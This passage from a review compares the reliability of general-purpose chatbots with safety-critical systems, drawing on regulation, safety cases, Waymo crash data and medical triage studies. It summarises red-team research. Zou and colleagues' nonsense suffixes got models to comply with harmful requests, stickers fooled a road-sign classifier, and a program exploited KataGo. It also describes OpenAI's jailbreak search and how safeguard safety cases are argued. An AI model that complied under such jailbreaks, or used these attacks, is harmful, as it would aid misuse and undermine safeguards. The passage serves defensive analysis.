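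Other duties apply to high-risk uses, which include selecting job applicants, some medical devices and safety components of the electricity supply. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, but unlike any of the American laws, it ties accuracy claims to an intended purpose. A company that adapts a chatbot for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own safety laws.

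Most of the high-risk duties have not yet begun. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that delay the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers a chatbot on general sale but not a version used only by an army.

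### The two kinds of practice compared

Standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for systems with a narrow purpose. In a review of what is missing for general-purpose ones, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that emerging safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. The main differences are these:

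| | General-purpose chatbot | Safety-critical system |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Almost any task the developer doesn't prohibit | A stated function in stated conditions |
| Hazard analysis | Detailed for a few catastrophes, patchy for ordinary uses | Covers all the hazards that engineers can identify |
| Reliability target | Usually to do better than the previous model | Often a maximum rate of dangerous failures |
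| Independence of review | Outsiders run some tests, but the company decides | Usually a regulator or separate assessor |
| Change control | The company repeats its own tests and releases the update | Engineers analyse each change, and major ones may need new approval |
| Incident reporting | Required for catastrophic risks in some US states and for serious harm in the EU | Required for accidents and often for near misses |
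| Burden of proof | The developer may release a model unless a law or regulator prevents it | The manufacturer must justify the system before use |

The right-hand column is a little idealised. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons don't set a maximum failure rate. The left-hand column describes companies that publish a lot about their models. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies use such documents unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list how people could misuse their systems. OpenAI does this for some dangers, and its cyberattack scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the international financial system.

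### Khlaaf's criticism of "safety" and "assurance"

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and was the lead author of a 2022 hazard analysis of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf argues that AI developers have confused safety with alignment, meaning that a model does what people intend. A system can do what its designers intended and still be unsafe, like the MCAS flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Khlaaf also objects to using the word "assurance" for model tests that are not derived from the hazards of a particular use. To address these problems, Khlaaf proposes defining a system's operating conditions in advance, as developers of self-driving cars do.

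In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", replacing established methods and terms with vaguer ones. They trace today's limits on acceptable risk to the first analyses of nuclear systems, and argue that society should decide how much risk to accept from AI too. In their view, the companies are making this decision instead, and the weaker standards make it easier for foundation models to enter military use.

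The Astra card supports the complaint about terminology. OpenAI's main measure in its tests of challenging prompts is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses that its policies do not prohibit. A polite, well-meant and wrong answer about a drug dose could count as safe. OpenAI explains what it measures, but a hospital manager who saw only the label could easily misunderstand it.

The wider accusation is less convincing. OpenAI's work on biological weapons and cyberattacks addresses deliberate misuse, which conventional safety engineering often leaves to security specialists. Khlaaf and West regard some of the more extreme AI risks as speculative, but a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems is a present danger. A company can take that danger seriously and also measure ordinary reliability.

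### The developers' replies

Developers can point to growing work on safety cases for frontier models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument such a case could use: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

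The argument from inability is the most developed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious harm, chooses tasks that any model capable of that harm should manage, and shows that the model fails them even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. OpenAI's case that Astra is below Critical in biology has roughly this form. The argument no longer works for cyberattacks, because Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws.

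OpenAI therefore has to rely on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to argue for them. Red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a model of attackers' behaviour converts this into an estimate of how much misuse they prevent. OpenAI reasons similarly when it accepts that some jailbreaks will probably always exist and tries to make them harder to find. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

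These cases meet part of Khlaaf's objection, because they start from a hazard and give outsiders an argument to challenge. But their conclusion is only that a model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Someone who wants to use the model to check cargo manifests or drug doses would need another case, with different evidence.

A list of chatbot uses can be useful without being complete. Developers correctly argue that nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot, and Ziosi and colleagues add that what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around it. But a company with a billion users can see which uses are common and which are dangerous, and its records could give it a better operational profile than most carmakers have. The US standards agency NIST recommends separate risk profiles for particular uses, such as in healthcare. OpenAI's tests for clinicians,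 teenagers and people in distress show that developers can select important uses and test for them.

The developers' strongest reply is that mass use reveals failures quickly. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it, but a chatbot that has a billion conversations a day would produce it about 100 times daily. Airlines worldwide make about 100,000 flights a day, so a failure that happened once in ten million flights would occur about once every 100 days. Chatbot developers can also correct some failures within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

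Fixing failures after release works best when users notice them and the harm is reversible. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to spot, and most people who received it came to no lasting harm. Subtle factual errors mostly go unreported. Developers could find more of them by paying pharmacists to check random samples of conversations about drug doses, with suitable privacy protections. Publishing the results for each model version would give hospitals an error rate for a defined use, which they could compare with the highest rate they would accept.

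## Failures that recur across different kinds of neural network

A chatbot and a car's object detector usually contain separately trained networks, so nobody can calculate the error rate of one from that of the other. They may still share weaknesses, because developers trained both by adjusting weights until the outputs fitted examples. Researchers have found four such weaknesses in both language models and vision or steering systems. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, goes further, arguing that the failures of chatbots and self-driving cars foreshadow those of AI weapons.

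### Distribution shift

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training examples about equally well but can give quite different outputs on other inputs. The examples don't determine which of these settings the training algorithm finds, so a network that does well on familiar inputs may do badly on unfamiliar ones.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well when one sensor supplied slanted views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When another sensor looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although Defense One's December 2021 report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, calls the change a subtle tweak.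 It is therefore unclear which of them mattered. The test is a good illustration of distribution shift, but it is a poor measurement of it because the report also gives no sample size and no accuracy figure for the first sensor.

Language models have the same weakness. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A year later, OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, decoded 92% of the most likely messages correctly and 47% of the least likely.

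The two failures have similar causes, but there is no evidence that their failure modes are similar. GPT-4 tended to replace the hidden message with a more ordinary one, while Simpson did not say whether the missile program missed targets or reported false ones. The failure rates are unrelated because they depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs each system receives in use, and a model trained on a large part of the internet may receive them much less often than a detector trained on a few missiles.

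### Misleading cues

Sometimes a feature of the training examples correlates with the right answer without being the reason for it. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could tell which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so a pneumonia detector could score well partly by recognising the hospital system. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the detector gave the patient with pneumonia the higher score 93% of the time on new images from the same two systems, but only 82% of the time on images from a third.

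A controller can pick up such cues too. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example in 2019 of a car that learns to drive by copying a human. If the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can fit the training data perfectly by braking when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking.

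In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on school maths problems with irrelevant remarks added. In one problem, someone picks 190 kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Across the whole test, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview and by about 65 for a small Microsoft model. A likely explanation is that school maths problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed.

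Again, the same cause produces different failure modes: a wrong diagnosis, a car that doesn't brake and a wrong sum. Ordinary testing tends to miss all three because test examples from the same source as the training examples contain the same cue. The failures appear only when the cue doesn't match the right answer, and how often that happens depends on the operational profile.

### Adversarial inputs

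An adversarial input is one designed to make a network fail. A simplified network shows why this can be easy. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight, which is +1 for half the pixels and −1 for the other half, and then adds up the results. If an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens the others by the same amount, the change is hardly visible, but the total rises by 100. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel by much the same method that training uses to adjust the weights.

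In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. A network for classifying road signs labelled it as a 45 mph speed limit in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers tested only the classifier, so a self-driving car that also used a map of stop signs might still have stopped.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of apparent nonsense that, when added to a harmful request, made the model comply. They then tried the strings on other companies' models. The attack worked on nearly nine in ten requests to GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but on only 2% of those to Claude 2.

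The vulnerability therefore recurs, but its rate varied more than fortyfold among systems that shared a method and even a task. An individual attack can transfer between separately trained networks if they take the same kind of input, but Zou's text strings would have no effect on a stop-sign classifier, which takes images.

A very good average record gives a system little protection against an opponent trying to make it fail. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudged. An enemy looking for a weapon's weaknesses would try something similar.

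### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers sort a system's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group k) × |accuracy in group k − confidence in group k|

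*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reports a calibration error of about 17 percentage points for one network that sorted images into 100 categories. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using images kept out of training, reduced the error to about one point. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives a calibration error of 0.7 points on one set of exam questions after the first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text, and 7.4 points after the later stages.

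The image network and GPT-4 both became poorly calibrated, but for different reasons. Training kept raising the image network's confidence after it already classified nearly all the training images correctly. GPT-4 was well calibrated until OpenAI trained it to be a helpful chatbot.

The Air Force program was much worse calibrated. According to Simpson, it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" when it was right about 25% of the time. The "success rate" in the headline is misleading because the 90% was the program's own estimate. Guo's correction might not have helped, since Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration tends to deteriorate under distribution shift, even in networks corrected this way.

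### Cummings's argument from chatbots to cars to weapons

Cummings began her argument in 2023, after working as a senior safety adviser at the US road-safety agency NHTSA. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. She argued that both use statistics to guess the next word or steering input without understanding the situation, so both will perform poorly when conditions differ from their training data.

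One of her examples fits this well. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its software had predicted where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected laser data that showed the bus's actual position. Some of her other evidence concerns coding mistakes, which can happen in software without a neural network. The essay makes a good case that cars and chatbots share some causes of failure, but the experiments above give little reason to expect them to fail in the same ways or at the same rates.

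In 2025 Cummings called for a ban on generative AI in the control or guidance of any weapon until developers can model and predict its hallucinations. She argues that weapons have to work under great uncertainty. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States bombed a building with an English sign labelling it a baby milk factory. Whoever chose the target had to judge whether the sign was a trick. She says that generative AI can't reason reliably about such cases, that its hallucinations add to the uncertainty, and that human supervisors wouldn't have time to correct it.

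Much of Cummings's evidence about reasoning comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Without substantial human help, it succeeded in about 12% of planning attempts, and it completed about 10% of route-planning tasks. Newer models have done better. Her claim that generative AI can't do mathematics reliably is also out of date, given GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The 53% she later cited as the best spatial reasoning score came from image generators.

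Better scores don't meet her condition, however, because a model can become much more accurate without anyone learning which kinds of input still cause errors. She wants to know which circumstances make hallucinations more likely, so that designers can prevent or prepare for them. In the formula for the overall failure rate, this means knowing qᵢ for each class of input.

Cummings's condition may still be too strict for some uses, because engineers can tolerate unpredictable errors in a component if the rest of the system reliably contains them. She argues that the risk stays unacceptable even when generative AI is only one part of a larger control system. Her evidence is the hallucination rates of the models alone, which don't measure how many errors would get past limits on where a gun can point. Her case is stronger for targeting, because a wrong target may be well within the area where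 the gun is allowed to point.

The third step came in February 2026. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that self-driving cars can show how AI weapons will fail. Armed forces publish little about their failures, whereas car companies have to report crashes to the US government. She sorts crashes in California into four categories:

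| Category | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for no apparent reason and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | The car doesn't allow for a lorry that is reversing |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning error | 7% | The car chooses a path too close to a cyclist |

The paper dates these crashes to 2023, but according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), the underlying study covered more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars from December 2021 to November 2023.

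In this paper, Cummings opposes a general ban on AI in weapons because the same AI also runs smart home devices and plans aircraft routes. That reason would also count against her proposed ban on generative AI, although a government can ban one use of a technology and allow the rest.

### How many crashes began with a false detection?

The word "possible" matters in the first category because a car may be hit from behind after braking for a shadow, or after stopping properly at a red light while the driver behind was looking at a phone. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the car's software detected and what was really on the road.

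Cummings points out that about 30% of human crashes involve a car being struck from behind, compared with 50% for self-driving cars. Goodall (2021), her source for the human figure, doesn't favour sudden braking as the explanation. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* covers test cars in California from 2014 to early 2020. Other vehicles hit them from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for human-driven cars in general and 7.6 for those in business and industrial areas.

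The difference from human drivers in such areas came mainly from cars that were standing still:

| Struck from behind, per million miles | Self-driving test cars | Human-driven cars in business and industrial areas |
|---|---|---|
| While stopped | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| While moving | 8.4 | 6.5 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Goodall concluded that when and where the cars stopped was a more plausible factor than how hard they braked. This doesn't rule out false detections, since a car might brake for a phantom obstacle and have stopped by the time the next vehicle arrives.

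Legal fault doesn't reliably show whether a self-driving car's error contributed to a crash either. *CrashML Analyzer* (2026) examined 563 California crash reports from 2019 to 2024 and found the self-driving car fully at fault in 22.6% of cases. But under traffic law, the driver behind is usually at fault, even if the car in front stopped for no good reason.

Cummings's own estimates also differ. In 2025 she wrote that false detections had caused about twice as many crashes as missed detections, but under the 2026 categories they caused five times as many. If missed detections caused 10% of crashes, false detections caused about 20% by the earlier estimate and 50% by the later one. The 30% of crashes that make up the difference may have had another cause.

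A type of crash can also make up a large share of a system's crashes even when its rate is low. Waymo publishes its injury crashes by type, alongside the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. Up to June 2026, Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half the 169 expected for human drivers. These crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17% of the human ones, because Waymo's other injury crashes are even further below the number expected for human drivers.

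### From a braking car to a weapon

Cummings calls cars' false detections hallucinations, but they arise differently from a chatbot's. A chatbot invents a fact mainly because its training rewarded plausible text and guessing. A detector reports an object that isn't there because something in the image, perhaps a shadow or low sun, produced a score above the threshold. A remedy for one problem, such as training a chatbot to answer "I don't know" or adding a radar to a car, does nothing for the other. Cummings also traces the cars' failures to the non-determinism of neural networks, but a car whose detector has fixed weights could brake for the same shadow every time.

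The balance between false and missed detections may not carry over from cars to weapons even if they use the same detector. A car's designers can accept many false detections to avoid missing a pedestrian, but a false detection by a weapon may mean firing at civilians. The weapon's designers therefore have reason to set the detection threshold higher, which would result in fewer false detections and more missed ones.

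The second category is probably more relevant to war, because self-driving cars had trouble with people who behaved unusually, and an enemy will do so on purpose. Cummings's main example is a Cruise car that struck a pedestrian in October 2023, after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The car braked and stopped on top of her, then drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. It had no sensors underneath, and its software no longer took account of a person its cameras had detected moments earlier. This combination of events was rare, and the designers had not prepared for it.

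She recommends testing AI weapons on physical ranges as well as in simulators, because simulators contain the problems that their designers thought of. Car developers had expected missed detections and planning errors, but they learned about phantom braking only when cars drove on public roads. Her advice is sound even if cars and weapons fail in different ways.

She herself says that most AI in today's weapons consists of hand-written rules. These weapons share only the name "AI" with a self-driving car's vision system, so the crash categories are almost irrelevant to them. The comparison applies to newer weapons that use neural networks to recognise targets.

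### Waymo's safety record

If the weaknesses of neural networks made every system that relies on them dangerous, Waymo's cars should crash often. Up to June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with the number to expect from human drivers:

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
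| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 or 94 | −93% |

Waymo gets the human figures by combining police crash records with estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

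Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and the human drivers in the comparison include drunk ones and people in old cars. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo does better than the present mix of drivers, but not necessarily better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events. Allowing only for chance in that count, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts deaths together with serious injuries, so these figures don't give the fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock asked about.

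*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but this figure is based on 13 crashes and is also compatible with no reduction. Waymo's car was empty in nearly half of its 64 reportable crashes, which makes comparisons of injuries look better for Waymo because there were fewer people to hurt.

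Cummings's earlier calculation had given the opposite result. Land Line reports that she found about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles for Waymo and 224 for human drivers. But the companies had to report even tiny scrapes, and Teoh and colleagues judged that only about 18% of Waymo's crashes might have been worth reporting to the police. Applying that share to her figure gives about 180, slightly below the human rate. Cummings considered the rates too unreliable for a scientific comparison and examined the causes of the crashes instead.

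Waymo's record shows that a system can depend on neural networks and still have fewer crashes than human drivers. But Waymo's cars have advantages that a weapon may lack. They stay in areas the company has chosen, use several kinds of sensor and can usually stop when something is unclear, and few people are trying to defeat them. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because the company did not publish the necessary mileage.

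Crash figures can also miss dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025 because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses. This is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing.

### Do remote staff explain the record?

Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, arguing that all self-driving is "human-assisted driving". Every self-driving company employs staff who help its cars remotely. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026).

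Waymo says that its remote staff answer questions from its cars, for example about a confusing road layout, but don't watch the cars continuously, and that a car can reject their advice. Waymo also told Congress that these staff had never moved its cars remotely on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The safety engineer Philip Koopman is not persuaded by such distinctions. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a car that "phones a friend" is not really in autonomous mode at that moment.

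Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to say. The number of staff puts only a loose limit on the number of requests. If each request took a minute, 70 people on duty around the clock could answer about 700,000 a week, or one for every six miles the cars drove.

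Remote staff can hardly be the reason that Waymo's cars avoid sudden collisions. Waymo told the senator that the delay for its American staff is 150 milliseconds in each direction. If a person then needs a second to react, a car at 30 mph travels about 17 metres before the advice arrives. Staff can still keep a car out of situations it would handle badly, but they can also make things worse. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

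Cummings is therefore right that the record reflects the work of the cars and the staff together. This doesn't invalidate the comparison with human drivers, because passengers and pedestrians experience the whole service. But it limits what the record can show about systems that can't stop and get human help, such as a missile that has a second to identify its target or has lost its radio link to jamming.

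## Whether results on one task predict failures on another

Two systems can share a weakness even when one system's results don't help predict the other's. Researchers directly measure how well results in one setting predict results in another by testing the same models in both and comparing the scores. Most of these studies compare closely related tasks, such as recognising animals in photographs from different places.

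### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern much more widely, including in satellite images and wildlife photographs. A model's accuracy on images like its training data correlated strongly with its accuracy on images that differed from that data. This held across network designs, amounts of training data and training times. An engineer choosing between two classifiers for a new location can therefore usually pick the one that did better at the old location.

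Accuracy can fall even when scores in two settings are strongly correlated. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar images, and 60%, 68% and 76% on new ones. The correlation is perfect, yet every model makes at least twice as many errors on the new images. The engineer can predict a fourth model's score on the new images only because the first three were tested on both sets. But this method requires only overall scores, whereas the transportability formula requires a failure rate for each class of input.

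Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations, for example with some artificial distortions of images and with tissue samples from different hospitals. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the correlation can become negative, so that models that score better on familiar data tend to do worse on shifted data. This can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features. A model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to irrelevant features, and this may do little harm until those features change.

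Checking whether the correlation holds in a new setting normally requires labelled examples from that setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a check that needs no labels, based on how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. When the networks' accuracy in the new setting is linearly related to their accuracy in the original one, their agreement tends to follow nearly the same line. A carmaker could try this on unlabelled video from a new city, but it would still be comparing networks that do the same task.

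### Similar averages, different failures

In these studies each model contributes one point to the correlation, and each point is an average. The correlation therefore contains no information about which cases a model gets wrong. Suppose two language models answer 100 routine questions about drug doses and 100 unusual ones:

| Correct answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
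| Unusual questions | 80 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| – about children | 50 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| – about kidney patients | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Model B is better on both sets, as the correlation would predict. But it gets 14 of the questions about children wrong, while Model A gets none wrong, so a children's hospital that went by the averages would buy the worse model for its patients. The two models share no errors on the unusual questions. The errors of real language models are correlated, so they overlap more than this, but seldom completely.

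*FDE-Bench* (2026) provides a real example. It tests whether AI agents can set up the environment that a piece of software needs. The best of seven agents, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 75% of the tasks, but 92.6% of the tasks were completed by at least one agent. These percentages imply that there were 136 tasks and that Gemini failed 34 of them. Other agents completed 24 of those 34. Some of this difference may be luck, since an agent that fails a task once may succeed on a second attempt.

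### Predicting success on individual questions

Someone who can solve hard equations can usually do simple sums too, but AI is less predictable. Leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at some that seem simpler, which is why Bengio and colleagues call AI's capabilities "jagged". In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe ADeLe, a method intended to predict success on each question from the abilities the question demands.

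They begin by rating each question on 18 scales of their own, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

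The researchers then profile a model by having it answer all the questions and plotting, for each scale, how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Each plot includes only questions on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average score from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

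One can then compare the profile with the demands of a new question. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model. Each program estimates its model's probability of success from a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

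To score such a program, they take a question the model got right and one it got wrong, and see how often the program gave the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to predict success directly from the text of the question. These are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

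| What the program had to predict | Using ADeLe ratings | Using the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a pharmacist has time to check one answer in ten. If the predictions for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then with a score of 0.75, checking the riskiest tenth would catch about a third of the errors. With a score of 0.84, it would catch about half, and checking at random would catch a tenth. On an unfamiliar kind of question, the predictions would help, but the pharmacist would still miss most of the errors.

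ADeLe is better at predicting how many questions a model will get wrong than which ones. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities of success differed from the actual success rates by less than four percentage points on average. An error of that size is small enough to choose between a model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 90%, but far too large to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 questions.

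The predictions for reasoning models also transferred less well to new benchmarks. For GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the collection has too few questions that strong models get wrong. If so, the problem has probably grown, because today's leading models are far stronger than o1.

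The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. This may be a misreading of the 0.88 above, which applies to familiar tasks and is not the share of correct predictions. The summary also says studies of AI "reasoning" disagree because some tests are more demanding than others, and the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one.

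Two follow-ups from February 2026 extend the method. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* ties the levels to the estimated share of the world's population that could answer each question. In any subject, a question that one person in 100 could answer counts as twice as hard as a question that one in ten could. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* adds propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. This could matter for errors like sycophancy, where a model could answer correctly but doesn't.

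ADeLe's scales so far cover only text. Zhou and colleagues left out robotics and systems that work with images, so an ADeLe profile of a chatbot can't predict anything about a car's object detector.

### From medical tests to patients

A model can also do well on a task but fail when ordinary people use it for the same task. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models, chosen at random. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

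| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a condition.

Information got lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, because only about a third of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency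 care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when working alone, they had more chances to be right. This doesn't affect the results for choosing a course of action, where the gap is much smaller, though still serious.

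Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted the results. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did little better. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but the scenarios they found hard were not the ones real people found hard. With only ten scenarios, the trial could have missed a modest relationship, but it doesn't support using simulated patients in place of real people.

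Participants in the trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. It is unclear how much this has narrowed the gap, because the most relevant studies of newer models tested them without patients.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used cases written by doctors to test ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

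Part of this failure may come from the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave similar cases to five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in an exam format with fixed options, but 70.1% when given messages like those a patient might write. An exam can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it would be in conversation. But the researchers wrote the patients' messages, so the test left out the difficulty real people have describing their symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical benchmarks in general for skipping this stage.

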